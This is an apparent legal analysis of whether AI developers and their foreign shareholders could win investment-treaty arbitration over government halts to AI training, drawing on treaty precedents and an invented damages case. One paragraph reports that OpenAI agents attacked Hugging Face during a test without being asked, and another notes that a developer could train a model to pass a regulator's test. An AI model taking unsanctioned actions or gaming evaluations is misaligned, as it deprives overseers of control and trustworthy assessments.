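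Anthropic received both a request and an order from the US government in June 2026. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix a weakness in the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, or withdraw it, and that Amodei refused. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company by letter to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

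If Anthropic had withdrawn the models when asked, a foreign shareholder would have struggled to show that the state had acted. Lutnick's letter made the state's role clear. But the order restricted access to finished models and did not restrict training, and the government relaxed it after about two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

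A government might also order a halt while a company is already pausing its training. If the company had planned to pause for six weeks, the order would cause no loss from missed training until those six weeks were over.

### Moratoria on data centres

Several governments have stopped companies from building data centres, usually because of their demand for electricity. Singapore imposed a moratorium in 2019 and began to lift it in phases from 2022, though it still approves few new centres. Ireland's energy regulator stopped new data centres around Dublin from connecting to the grid in 2021. It effectively ended that moratorium in December 2025, but new centres must have on-site generation or batteries that match the power they can draw from the grid. In the United States, legislators in at least eleven states have introduced moratorium bills, and local moratoria are already in force.

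Quinn Emanuel collected these examples in an alert advising data-centre investors as prospective claimants. The firm had good reason to mention any treaty claim over the moratoria, but it mentioned none.

One reason for the lack of claims is that the moratoria mostly stopped new projects, and a company with only a pending application has a weak case, as Windstream's competitors in Ontario would have had. Many of the companies also lacked a treaty. American companies run much of Dublin's data-centre industry, but Ireland has no investment treaty with the United States. In American towns the developer is often an American company, which cannot bring a treaty claim against its own government. Singapore has a trade agreement that protects American investors, but a company that could not build there could build across the border in Malaysia.

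Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 American data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to a count that Quinn Emanuel cites. Even a foreign owner could not base a claim on much of this opposition, because neighbours who protest or sue are not the state.

A moratorium on construction also affects AI training only slowly, because developers can keep training models in existing data centres and build new ones elsewhere.

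### Developers halted by their own government

If the United States ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training, neither company could bring a treaty claim against its own government. They would have to sue in American courts, perhaps arguing that the government had taken their property without compensation. A Chinese developer halted by Beijing would be in the same position. Companies based in the United States and China train most of the world's most capable models, so the halts with the largest effect would leave the halted developers without a treaty claim.

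The same rule applies to restrictions on investing abroad. The United States bars its citizens and companies from some investments in Chinese AI developers, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, another law firm's advice to prospective claimants. An American fund that loses a profitable deal because of the ban cannot use a treaty against its own government. The Chinese developer that loses the funding cannot bring a claim either, because it has made no investment in the United States.

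### Foreign shareholders

Foreigners who own shares in an American developer may have a claim when the developer does not. The United States' trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea let investors bring arbitrations, and they define an investment much as the American treaty with Rwanda does. The Rwanda treaty's definition, which Lightfoot and colleagues reproduce, lists shares as an example and covers any asset with the characteristics of an investment, such as a commitment of capital, an expectation of profit or the acceptance of risk.

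Some of Anthropic's shareholders could fit this description. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, has also bought shares. State ownership would not necessarily rule out a claim by GIC, since Vattenfall belonged to the Swedish state when it brought its claim against Germany.

Other large investors are not covered by such a treaty. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and the Emirati fund MGX has also invested in OpenAI. The United States has no treaty with Japan or the United Arab Emirates that would let either investor start an arbitration. Two foreign investors could therefore lose the same amount from the same order, but only the one covered by a treaty could bring a claim.

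Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so people in Seoul and Singapore can now buy them. A small shareholder might technically own a protected investment, but arbitration would cost too much to justify a small claim unless many shareholders could pool their claims.

Shareholders also have to show that the loss is theirs. A training halt would harm the developer directly, and its owners would lose money only because the company became less valuable, which lawyers call reflective loss. The United States has long argued that under its own agreements, a minority shareholder can claim only for direct losses, such as those it suffers when the state denies it a dividend or a vote. On that view, SK Telecom could not recover the fall in the value of its Anthropic shares.

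Tribunals have not always agreed. In *GAMI v. Mexico* (2004), a NAFTA tribunal let an American company with about 14% of a Mexican sugar producer bring its own claim over the seizure of the producer's mills, although the company lost on the merits. The shareholders of Devas recovered money from India in proportion to their holdings, but under treaties India had signed with countries other than the United States. Mason, an American hedge fund that had owned shares in a Samsung company, won about $32 million in 2024 under the agreement between the United States and South Korea, after the tribunal found that Korean officials had improperly influenced a merger vote. Mason's case is a weaker precedent for a training halt than it looks, because the merger terms harmed Mason as a shareholder, while a halt would harm the developer itself.

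If tribunals do accept claims for reflective loss, one order could lead to several arbitrations, as India's cancellation of the Devas satellite contract did.

Lenders might have claims too. Quinn Emanuel reports that the data-centre industry borrowed at least $200 billion in 2025, some of it secured by chips. Many treaties list loans and bonds as investments, but some exclude short-term commercial debt. A lender whose borrower keeps paying has lost nothing, so these claims would matter mainly if a halt made a developer or data-centre company default.

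### A data centre in another country

A developer has its best chance of treaty protection if it owns a data centre abroad and the host government orders it to stop training there. Such a developer has buildings, equipment and usually a local subsidiary, so it can easily show that it has invested in the country. Foreign investment of this kind is growing quickly. Data centres accounted for more than 20% of the world's greenfield investment in 2025, according to UNCTAD figures cited by Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*. (A greenfield investment is a new foreign operation built from scratch.)

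Whether a treaty applies depends on both the investor's home country and the country where it invests. An American developer with a data centre near Seoul could bring a claim under the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea. But Quinn Emanuel's examples of American AI investment abroad are Microsoft's $15.2 billion commitment in the United Arab Emirates, Google's $15 billion project in India and a planned xAI facility in Saudi Arabia. The United States has no investment treaty with any of these three countries that allows investors to bring arbitration claims. The companies might still be covered if they own the projects through a subsidiary in a country that has such a treaty with the host country.

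American companies have patchy protection in Europe too. The United States has investment treaties with several central and eastern European countries, including Poland and Romania, but none with Germany, France or the United Kingdom.

Chinese developers could use many more treaties, since China has signed over a hundred. But many of the older ones let a tribunal decide only how much compensation a state owes for an expropriation. A Chinese developer relying on one of these treaties might be unable to arbitrate a complaint that a halt was unfair.

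Developers also rent much of their computing power. Anthropic has committed $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud business, its main training partner, according to International Business Times UK. If a country ordered Amazon's data centres to stop all training, Amazon would have its own complaint. If the order applied only to developers, the data-centre owner would only lose a customer, like Methanex, whose customers made the banned fuel additive. The owner could often rent the chips to someone else.

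### Serving a country from abroad

A developer can have millions of users in a country where it has no office, staff or servers. Lightfoot and colleagues, two of whom work for the law firm Cooley, give the example of Meta, which has users in almost every country but offices in only 37. They warn that a tribunal might treat a developer in this position as a trader instead of an investor.

The developer can argue that part of an investment may lie outside the host country. The tribunal in *LESI v. Algeria* accepted that a contractor could commit resources from its home country if it devoted them to the project abroad. In *European Media Ventures v. Czech Republic*, the tribunal found that a foreign company's contract with a local television station was an investment in the Czech Republic because it concerned a licence to broadcast there. Eftekhar suggests that an AI company might qualify if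 the country makes it obtain a licence or install servers. A company that only sells subscriptions over the internet has a much weaker argument.

A developer that sells its models in a country but trains them abroad would rarely need to challenge a training halt there, because a country usually can't stop computation outside its borders. The country could refuse to admit models trained in breach of a halt. The developer would then lose sales there, but its data centre and training run would still be abroad. The American water users in *Bayview* lost their claim against Mexico for a similar reason, because their investments were in Texas.

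Export controls on chips raise the same problem. The United States could halt a training run in Malaysia by blocking exports of the chips it needs. A Malaysian developer might suffer a total loss, but its investment would be in Malaysia. Even if a treaty with the United States covered Malaysian investors, the developer would have to show that it had also invested in the United States, and ordering chips from an American supplier looks like ordinary trade rather than investment.

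### Orders from the European Union

A European halt could come from the European Union instead of a national government. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and fine a company that refuses. This power covers the sale of models, so using it would not by itself stop anyone from training one.

Suppose the Commission restricts an American model throughout the EU, and the developer has a subsidiary in Poland. The developer is covered by an investment treaty with Poland but not by one with the EU. Because the Commission would deal with the company directly, Poland could answer that it had done nothing. The developer would need a Polish measure to challenge, such as a national regulator's order to switch off its servers.

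If Poland did issue such an order because EU law required it, the result could depend on which treaty the claim was brought under. In *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012), a Belgian energy company challenged Hungary's termination of a long-term electricity contract after the European Commission had ruled against such contracts. The tribunal thought it would be absurd to hold Hungary liable for doing what a binding EU decision required. But the company relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, which the EU had also joined. The EU is not a party to the US treaty with Poland, so a tribunal might decide that Poland's duties to the EU do not excuse breaking its promises under that treaty.

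*Micula v. Romania* (2013) gives the investor some support. Romania withdrew tax incentives to meet the conditions for joining the EU, and a tribunal ordered it to compensate two Swedish investors under Romania's treaty with Sweden. But Romania was not yet bound by EU law as a member when it withdrew the incentives. A member state left no choice by EU law would have a better defence.

The EU has also signed agreements with Canada and Singapore that would let investors bring claims against the EU itself. Every member state must ratify those parts of the agreements, a process that has taken years. A French developer with a data centre in Sweden would face the same obstacle in European courts as RWE and Uniper did in their dispute with the Netherlands.

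### Chips, model weights and unfinished training runs

Treaty drafters did not have AI training in mind when they defined investment. Chips are the simplest asset to classify, because they are physical property in an identifiable building. A lease of land or a building also has an obvious location. A long-term electricity contract is less certain to qualify if a tribunal considers it alone, since buying power resembles an ordinary purchase of goods. However, tribunals often judge a project as a whole, and then the contract counts as part of a data-centre business.

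Model weights are harder to classify, though a treaty might cover them as intellectual property or other intangible property. Lightfoot and colleagues think that software, source code and data could qualify, but note that no tribunal has settled the question. A few treaties, including Canada's with Peru and Mexico's with China, use a closed list of assets, which would make it harder to argue that weights qualify.

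Domestic law also matters, because a treaty normally protects only property rights that exist under some country's law. A developer may treat its weights as a trade secret, but many countries do not recognise raw data as property. The tribunal in *Einarsson v. Canada*, which Lightfoot and colleagues list as pending, may have to decide whether data is an investment. The claimants own a company that collected seismic data at sea, and they say Canada disclosed the data without paying for it.

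The location of weights is just as uncertain. A developer can store identical copies in Oregon, Dublin and Singapore, and delete any of them in minutes. The copy stored in Singapore gets most of its value from work done elsewhere and customers all over the world. A tribunal would probably look for a more stable link to the country, such as a local subsidiary that owns or licenses the weights.

An unfinished training run is partly an asset and partly an activity. Developers regularly save the model's state during training in files called checkpoints, so they can restart after a fault. A checkpoint is a set of weights, and it raises the same questions as a finished model's weights. The run itself uses chips, electricity and staff, much as drilling uses an oil company's equipment. The developer also hopes to profit from the finished model, but expected sales alone may not be enough for an expropriation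 claim, as the tribunal in Methanex found.

If a government lifts the halt after a month, the developer can usually restart from the last checkpoint with most of its work intact. If the halt lasts two years, a competitor may have released a better model, and the checkpoint may be worth almost nothing even though the developer still has every file. An order to delete checkpoints would be a clearer loss because it would destroy an identifiable asset.

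A claimant's safest approach is to describe its investment as the local business that owns or uses all these assets. That makes it easier to show an investment in the host country, but harder to show that a training halt destroyed the investment, because the business can still run finished models.

### Moving a holding company

An American developer might try to gain treaty protection by placing a Singaporean company at the top of its group. Investment law sometimes allows owners to bring a claim against their own state through a foreign company. In *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), a tribunal agreed to hear a Lithuanian company's claim even though Ukrainians owned 99% of the company. The tribunal's president dissented and resigned, but the majority held that the treaty required only that the company be incorporated in Lithuania.

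Newer treaties often prevent investors from suing their own government through a foreign holding company. The American agreement with South Korea, for example, lets the United States deny protection to a Korean company if Americans own or control it and it has no substantial business in South Korea. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns about such clauses. A claim brought through an empty holding company would probably fail, but a real regional headquarters might still qualify for protection.

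Moving a company's ownership to another country to gain treaty protection can also be an abuse of process if a dispute is already foreseeable, as it was when Philip Morris did this before its claim against Australia. People have called for a halt to AI training for years, and Amodei has called for an industry slowdown and more regulation. These calls alone probably do not make a dispute foreseeable, because no government has to act on them. A published bill or a draft agreement between governments would be much stronger evidence.

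A conditional halt makes the date harder to determine. Suppose a 2027 law requires developers to stop training if a model reaches a certain measured capability, and the first model reaches it in 2030. A company that moved in 2028 could say that nobody knew then whether the halt would ever begin. The state could answer that the company could already read in the law exactly what would happen. A tribunal would probably ask how close the company's models were to the trigger when it moved, and the company's own test results might show this.

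The abuse argument is weaker against an ordinary investor who buys shares after such a law passes, because that investor has not restructured anything. However, the investor would struggle to argue that the halt was unexpected.

### How companies use treaties before an award

Technology investors have mostly used treaties to pressure governments, and few of their disputes have reached an award. In 2019, Uber gave Colombia notice of a dispute under the country's trade agreement with the United States. The company alleged expropriation and unfair treatment, and argued that the order against it was also a form of censorship. The dispute ended after a court revoked the order.

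Investors in Coupang, an American company that runs South Korea's largest online shop, have not had similar success. In November 2025 Coupang disclosed a data breach that affected about 33 million customer accounts, and several Korean agencies began investigating. In January 2026 two American investment funds, Greenoaks and Altimeter, objected that the response went far beyond the breach. They said it had cost investors billions of dollars, according to The Korea Herald's *Coupang investors seek US probe over South Korea's handling of data leak*. That report says the funds had "filed arbitration claims", but the Korean Justice Ministry described the document more precisely as a notice of intent, which allows arbitration to begin 90 days later, according to KBS World's *Coupang Investors Notify S. Korea of Intent to Seek ISDS Arbitration*. By mid-February South Korea had received another notice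 about the breach.

The funds also asked the US Trade Representative to investigate South Korea and consider tariffs. This gave South Korea a second reason to take the dispute seriously, since tariffs could take effect long before any award. Lee (2026) reports in *Coupang uses US lobbying to frame Korean sanctions as discrimination* that the US House Judiciary Committee accused South Korea in July of discriminating against Coupang. Min Byoung-dug, a Korean lawmaker, told Lee that the sanctions were about the company's conduct and that South Korea should keep law enforcement separate from trade talks.

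South Korea still fined Coupang a record 624.7 billion won in June. Between the company's disclosure of the breach and late September, its shares fell 50.7%, according to *Coupang's Korean dominance* (Lee, 2026). The 90 days had ended in April, but White & Case's alert, which cites events from that month, still lists the dispute among threatened arbitrations. The funds do not have to hurry, because the trade agreement generally gives investors three years to file.

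Shareholders sent the January notice, which matters because they can threaten the government while Coupang itself remains cautious. The company makes more than 90% of its sales in South Korea and has to deal with Korean regulators every day. But the investors and the company are closely tied. Greenoaks and related entities held more than $1.4 billion of Coupang's shares, and Greenoaks's founder sits on Coupang's board.

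The shareholders of an AI developer could act in the same way. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic promised to work more closely with the US government and to give it new models to test before release. A developer in that position has little interest in fighting its regulator publicly, but a foreign fund that owns its shares might be willing to.

The Coupang investors had their own government's support, but a developer might not if several countries agreed to halt training together. If the United States and South Korea both signed such an agreement, an American developer with a data centre near Seoul could still notify South Korea of a claim. But the developer would find it much harder to persuade the US government to threaten tariffs over a halt it had helped negotiate.

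## Whether an AI developer would win, and how much

A foreign AI developer would probably lose a treaty claim over a temporary halt to training if the host state had credible evidence of danger, treated domestic developers the same way and gave the company a realistic way to restart. Its chances would be much better if the state had made the company a specific promise about training or had left it waiting indefinitely. This judgment is based on treaty wording and the outcomes of disputes over other halts.

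| Case | Halt | Prior promise | Evidence for the halt | Process | Outcome | Sum for the investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethyl v. Canada | Ban on trade in a fuel additive | None reported | Canada said it could not find any to justify the ban | Act also breached a domestic trade agreement | Settled, 1998 | $13 million |
| Methanex v. United States | Ban on a fuel additive in California | None | State-ordered scientific study | Public hearings | State won, 2005 | None |
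| Chemtura v. Canada | Suspension of a pesticide | None | Disputed, but within acceptable scientific limits | Independent board, then a second assessment | State won, 2010 | None |
| Philip Morris v. Australia | Plain packaging | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | Dismissed as an abuse of process, 2015 | None |
| Philip Morris v. Uruguay | Limits on cigarette packaging | None about tobacco rules | International research | Few records of the decision | State won, 2016 | None |
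| Vattenfall v. Germany | Closure of two nuclear plants | Negotiated generating quotas | No new finding about German reactors | New law within five months of Fukushima | Settled, 2021 | €1.425 billion |
| Windstream v. Canada | Indefinite moratorium on offshore wind | 20-year electricity contract | Research mostly never completed | Talks with a body that had no instructions | Investor won, 2016; second claim failed, 2026 | C$25.2 million |
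| Lone Pine v. Canada | Permanent loss of gas permits | Exploration permit | Official report, with more study to follow | Law without compensation | State won by two votes to one, 2022 | None |
| Rockhopper v. Italy | Ban on oil production near the coast | Right to a concession, in the tribunal's view | Environment ministry had approved the project | End of an exemption for pending applications | Investor won, 2022; award annulled, 2025; claim refiled | About €190 million, since annulled |
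| RWE and Uniper v. Netherlands | Ban on coal power from 2030 | None established | Need to cut carbon emissions | Ten-year transition | Claims withdrawn | None |
| Devas shareholders and Deutsche Telekom v. India | Cancellation of a satellite contract | Signed lease of satellite capacity | Military needs mixed with civilian ones | Cancellation within days of a cabinet decision | Investors won both cases | $111.3 million and $93.3 million, plus interest |
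| Seda v. Colombia | Seizure of a property project | Official confirmation that the land was clear | A drug trafficker's allegation | Security defence raised three years into the case | State won, 2024 | None |

Every investor that obtained money, except Ethyl, had something more definite than permission to operate under the general law. It had a contract, a quota or, in Rockhopper's case, a statutory deadline that the tribunal treated as a right. That was not always enough, since Lone Pine held a permit and lost. A dozen or so cases under different treaties are too few to calculate odds from.

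### An invented case

Suppose a foreign AI developer agrees in January 2027 to build a data centre in a country whose investment treaty covers it. The industry minister signs an agreement promising the "AI training campus" a grid connection and a fixed tax rate for 20 years. In 2028 parliament passes a law that lets a regulator stop large training runs once a model reaches a stated capability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack without human help.

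In 2029 the regulator tests a checkpoint from the developer's unfinished run and declares that it has reached the trigger. The regulator then stops all large training runs in the country, and the halt lasts 18 months. Throughout the halt, the developer may run its finished models and rent out its chips.

### Whether 18 months is an expropriation

A brief halt is hard to challenge as expropriation. Lightfoot and colleagues think a prolonged block on a digital platform might qualify if it had no apparent public purpose. Eighteen months is a long time in AI development, but the halt had a stated purpose and ended.

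The developer would answer that the regulator gave no end date when it stopped the training run, so lenders and customers had to assume the halt might be permanent. By the time a tribunal hears the case, though, it will know how long the halt lasted, so a state has a much easier defence if it has already lifted the halt.

A training halt would also leave the developer free to use its chips to run finished models, for itself or for paying customers. Quinn Emanuel points out that much of the money spent on a data centre has limited alternative use once the equipment is in place, but this would mainly help an owner whose building the state had closed. The developer could reply that other halted companies would be renting out their chips at the same time, pushing prices down. But even if the site earned only 60% of what it would have earned from training, the loss would be much smaller than that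 of Windstream, which lost about 81% of its investment in a case where the tribunal still found no expropriation.

Debt could turn a temporary halt into a permanent loss. Quinn Emanuel says that lenders to data centres write the expected income into their loan conditions. A developer whose income falls short for 18 months may default, and its lenders could take the site before the halt ends. In *LARAH v. Uruguay*, a tribunal held Uruguay liable for conduct that damaged a company's access to finance, although the state had also organised a public campaign against the company's managers. The host state could answer that Windstream lost its access to finance too, and that the developer chose to borrow so much.

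The developer might ask the tribunal to consider the training project separately from the rest of its business, to make the loss look larger. This would help the developer less than it helped Rockhopper, which lost its entire oil field. On the figures used later in this section, an 18-month delay would reduce the project's value by about 19%, so the expropriation claim would probably fail.

### What the minister promised

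A claim of unfair treatment doesn't require such a large loss, so the developer would probably concentrate on it. The developer's best evidence would be the minister's agreement. Quinn Emanuel says the assurances most likely to support a claim include written tax agreements, binding permits, allocations of grid capacity and personal undertakings from authorised officials. It considers promotional statements and favourable general laws a weaker basis.

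Claims against Spain over renewable energy have tested this distinction on a large scale. A 2007 decree promised producers of renewable electricity a fixed price for the life of their plants, but Spain dismantled the scheme between 2010 and 2014. Investors have since brought more than fifty claims under the Energy Charter Treaty. According to Quinn Emanuel, tribunals were more willing to side with Spain when an investor had relied only on the general scheme, while investors with individual assurances recovered money. The distinction was probably less clear than that, because investors won a substantial majority of the awards and the 2007 decree was itself a general law.

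An individual contract doesn't guarantee success either. Italy promised solar producers fixed prices for twenty years through contracts with its grid operator, then cut the prices paid to existing plants by 17% to 25%. Tribunals have issued at least six awards on the merits, some for the investors and some for Italy.

In the invented case, the minister promised electricity and a tax rate. The developer would argue that the words "AI training campus" show that both sides meant the electricity for AI training. The state would reply that promising a factory electricity doesn't make every product of the factory legal. The state has the better argument, because the minister never promised to keep training legal or to pay if it became illegal. If he had, the developer would have a strong claim.

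The developer could also rely on the lack of any AI law when it invested. Eftekhar suggests that strict new rules could frustrate the expectations of an investor who had planned around their absence. But it would be odd if a country gave up its right to regulate a technology by being slow to do so. In an article on coal phase-outs, Zhu proposes that tribunals interpret investors' expectations in the context of the climate transition, while still holding states to specific commitments. A tribunal that took the same approach to AI would give little weight to general optimism in 2027, but would enforce a signed promise.

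### Whether the industry's own warnings count against it

The state would also quote the AI industry. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement among developers that AI might soon have to slow down, though no company could slow down alone without falling behind. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

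By 2026, the US government had begun to intervene in model releases. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. A developer that invested in January 2027 could hardly argue that government limits on AI were unforeseeable.

But the developer could quote the same people. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, but it did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training". President Trump then rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's September commentary, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both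 infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. An investor who believed all of them would have expected progress to slow, but not to stop for 18 months.

Amodei's detailed proposals help the state more. Lifland (2026) quotes them at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Amodei wants governments to be able to block internal training runs that present an unacceptable risk to the public, which is almost exactly the power the regulator used in the invented case. He also proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend it substantially. The waiting period is weaker evidence for the state, because it would restrict how developers use a finished model but not stop them from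 training another.

These statements would count more heavily against some claimants than others. Anthropic would find it hard to disown its chief executive's essays, but a competitor could say it never agreed with them. Employees who sign a letter do not speak for their employer. The date of the investment matters too. A company that built its data centre in 2024 could even quote Amodei's opinion that a pause made little sense when it was first proposed in 2023.

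The tribunal in Uruguay's tobacco case required cigarette companies to foresee even untried rules. By that standard, a developer investing in 2027 should have expected that some government might stop a training run. It did not have to expect an unfair halt, so the industry's warnings would not excuse a secret or discriminatory order.

### How much deference the regulator would get

Unlike with tobacco, experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and how to measure the danger. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block training but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

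Disagreement among experts would not defeat the state's defence. The Chemtura tribunal declined to decide which scientists were right, and Germany's Constitutional Court let parliament choose how much nuclear risk to accept. Lightfoot and colleagues think claims would be unlikely to succeed if a state restricts a new technology because its risks are untested or need further investigation. But they had wider deployment in mind, and an unfinished model has not reached the public.

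The state could respond by citing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test. Amodei says nobody had asked them to attack those targets, and fears that a more capable group of agents could cause catastrophic damage. The developer would reply that the attack involved another company's agents and, as Amodei acknowledges, hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The regulator's test of the developer's own checkpoint would be much better evidence, particularly if an independent laboratory had repeated it.

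A stronger argument for the developer is that the halt was disproportionate because it cost billions of dollars and added little safety. Lifland's group estimates that delaying a pretraining run (the long first stage of training) by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if other research continued. Rivals abroad could also keep training.

The state could reply that this estimate comes from one uncertain model, which Lifland thinks somewhat understates the delay, and that an 18-month halt is about thirteen times as long. Uruguay only had to show that its packaging rules could contribute to a reduction in smoking, not that they had already done so. A country also has its own reasons to stop a dangerous training run on its territory, even if it cannot reduce the risk elsewhere. A tribunal would probably defer to the regulator on whether the danger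 was real, and examine more closely whether the regulator needed to stop every large run for 18 months.

### Notice, disclosure and a way to restart

Amodei wants officials to use any power to block training through "a well-defined administrative process", so that their decisions are not arbitrary or secret. Investment tribunals also care about fair process, so a developer could lose the argument over the science but win the case because of how the regulator treated it.

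The regulator could defend issuing an order without advance notice. If it believes a model can attack other computers, a month's warning would defeat the purpose of the order. The Chemtura tribunal judged the process as a whole, so a hearing a few days after the halt might be enough. The developer would also have known what would trigger an order since the law passed in 2028.

Refusing to disclose the test results would be harder to defend. White & Case considers fair and equitable treatment especially relevant when a state restricts AI without public justification. The regulator may have good reasons not to publish everything. Criminals could learn from a detailed report how to carry out an attack, and a developer that knows the exact test could train its model to pass it. The regulator could still show the results to a few of the developer's staff or to an independent expert. If it shows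 them to nobody, the developer cannot correct a mistake. Huawei makes the same complaint about Sweden.

The conditions for restarting training would be the greatest legal risk for the state. Suppose the law allows training to resume once the developer proves its model is safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk from AI. Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to make AI safe once it is far more capable than humans. If Lifland is right, nobody could meet the condition, and the temporary halt would become a ban that parliament never voted for.

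Canada lost the first Windstream case because Ontario did so little to end its moratorium. The regulator would therefore need a record of which tests it ran during the 18 months, what it asked the developer for, and how quickly it answered. If it could not settle whether the model was safe, it could still end the project lawfully, as Ontario could have done.

The regulator should be careful about what it demands in return for permission to restart. Some recent trade agreements forbid or limit rules that make foreign companies hand over technology as a condition of doing business. Lightfoot and colleagues think such a clause might cover a demand for access to a company's models or algorithms, even if the government calls the demand a security measure. Inspecting the model on the developer's own servers would carry less risk than demanding a copy.

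### Exemptions for domestic and military projects

In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), a tribunal found that Canada had breached NAFTA's national treatment rule by favouring a local company for protectionist reasons. A government that stops a foreign developer's training run but lets a domestic developer continue a similar one risks the same finding. Suspicion of protectionism would be stronger for AI than for most products, because many governments openly support national AI companies.

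The state could justify treating a foreign developer differently from a domestic one by showing a difference in risk. If only the foreign developer's model reached the trigger, the two are arguably not in like circumstances. A limit based on computing power is a less clear case, because it may formally apply to everyone, but if only a foreign company owns enough chips to exceed it, the whole burden falls on that company. The state would argue that larger training runs are more dangerous, but it would need evidence for the level it chose, particularly if the largest domestic developer was just below it.

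A military exemption is easier to defend than a commercial one, because a defence ministry training a model for its own use does not compete with the developer for customers. But if the ministry hires a domestic company that later sells a version of the model commercially, the exemption starts to look like a subsidy. Any exemption also weakens the claim that the capability is too dangerous to develop. Canada's case against Ethyl's fuel additive had the same weakness, because companies could still make and sell the additive within a single province.

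### Which security clause applies

If the treaty has no security clause, the state must defend the halt as ordinary regulation, though the tribunal may still give it some deference. According to White & Case, the tribunal in *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020) deferred significantly to a national security decision that kept a foreign investor from gaining voting shares in its Canadian joint venture.

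Under a clause that allows "necessary" measures, the developer would point to milder ones, such as disconnecting the run from the internet or placing independent evaluators inside the company, as Amodei recommends. The state would have to explain why these would not have been enough. A clause like the one in India's treaty with Mauritius would be easier for the state to satisfy.

A self-judging clause as broad as Colombia's would probably defeat the claim. The state would need only a plausible link between the halt and its security, and a test showing the model could carry out cyberattacks would provide one. Under a narrower clause modelled on the GATT's, the developer would argue that an alarming test result is neither a war nor an emergency in international relations. The state could answer that a model capable of attacking other countries' networks might well cause such an emergency.

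Mixed motives could also weaken a security defence. Eftekhar expects governments to regulate AI partly to preserve jobs and protect domestic companies from foreign competitors. If ministers had mentioned either aim when they announced the halt, a tribunal might doubt that security required it, as one did in the case over India's cancelled satellite contract.

### What 18 months would be worth

Suppose the developer wins. All the figures in this valuation are invented. The developer had spent $600 million on the unfinished run, and on the day of the halt its future income from the finished model was worth $10 billion.

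A tribunal that awarded sunk costs would start from the $600 million and deduct the value of anything the developer could still use. The award would be small if the developer could restart from its last checkpoint, and most of the $600 million if it could not.

A discounted cash flow valuation measures what the developer lost by receiving income late. At a discount rate of 15% a year, delaying all of the income by 18 months reduces its present value from $10 billion to $10 billion ÷ 1.15^1.5, or about $8.11 billion, a loss of about $1.89 billion. The developer could not add its $600 million to this loss, because it had to spend that money to earn the $10 billion. It could add the cost of repeating the run only if it had to repeat it.

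The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes only one of them.

| Change to the invented case | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 10 ÷ 1.15^1.5 | $1.89 billion |
| The model had only a 40% chance of success, and would otherwise earn nothing | 4 − 4 ÷ 1.15^1.5 | $0.76 billion |
| The chips earn $700 million from other work during the halt | 1.89 − 0.70 | $1.19 billion |
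| Rivals continue, and the model is worth $6 billion at the restart | 10 − 6 ÷ 1.15^1.5 | $5.13 billion |
| The developer moves the run abroad and restarts after three months | 10 − 10 ÷ 1.15^0.25 | $0.34 billion, plus moving costs |
| Only the last six months of the halt were unfair | 10 ÷ 1.15 − 10 ÷ 1.15^1.5 | $0.59 billion |

The parties would argue most about whether the $10 billion was real. An unfinished model has no sales, and nobody can be sure how good it will be. The Windstream and Rockhopper tribunals disagreed about using future income to value a project that has not started operating. An oil field is also easier to value than a model because oil has a market price. The developer could point to its income from earlier models, while Windstream had no comparable income. The state would reply that a model's value depends on what competitors release. A valuation the developer had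 prepared for its investors before the dispute might persuade a tribunal more than one its lawyers ordered afterwards.

The discount rate may matter less than usual. States normally argue for a high rate because it reduces the value of future income, but a high rate also increases the share of that value lost to a delay. Suppose the $10 billion is the present value, at 15%, of a single payment due in five years. At 25%, that payment is worth $6.59 billion today, but the delay removes 28% of its value instead of 19%. The loss is about $1.87 billion, almost the same as at 15%.

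The developer also has to limit its loss where it reasonably can, for example by renting out its chips. Vattenfall reduced its claim when it sold unused quota from its closed plant. Quinn Emanuel observes that a software business can move its work elsewhere, while a large data centre cannot. A developer that can copy its checkpoint to another country may therefore lose much less than a company that owns only the data centre. If many countries halt training together, the developer has nowhere to move the run.

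However, a joint halt also stops the developer's rivals. If everyone stops for 18 months, the developer keeps its place in the market, and its existing models may sell for longer because nobody has released better ones. The loss is then at most the cost of the delay. If rivals continue, the developer's model may be out of date when training resumes, which is why the loss in the table rises to more than $5 billion. A country that halts only one developer could therefore face a much larger claim than a country that joins a wider halt.

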